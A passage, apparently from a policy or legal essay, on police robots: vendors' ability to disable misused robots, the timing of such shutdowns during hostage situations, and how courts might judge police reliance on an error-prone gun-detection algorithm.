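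It also recommends that vendors be able to disable robots that police misuse. This would make vendors share responsibility for what their customers do, but a shutdown should take effect only between incidents, since disabling a robot during a siege could leave a hostage unprotected.

Courts judge an officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) suggests that courts might also ask whether it was reasonable for police to use an algorithm at all. A department using a robot would then have to answer for relying on a gun detector it knew was wrong one time in five, even if the commander who trusted it had only seconds to decide.
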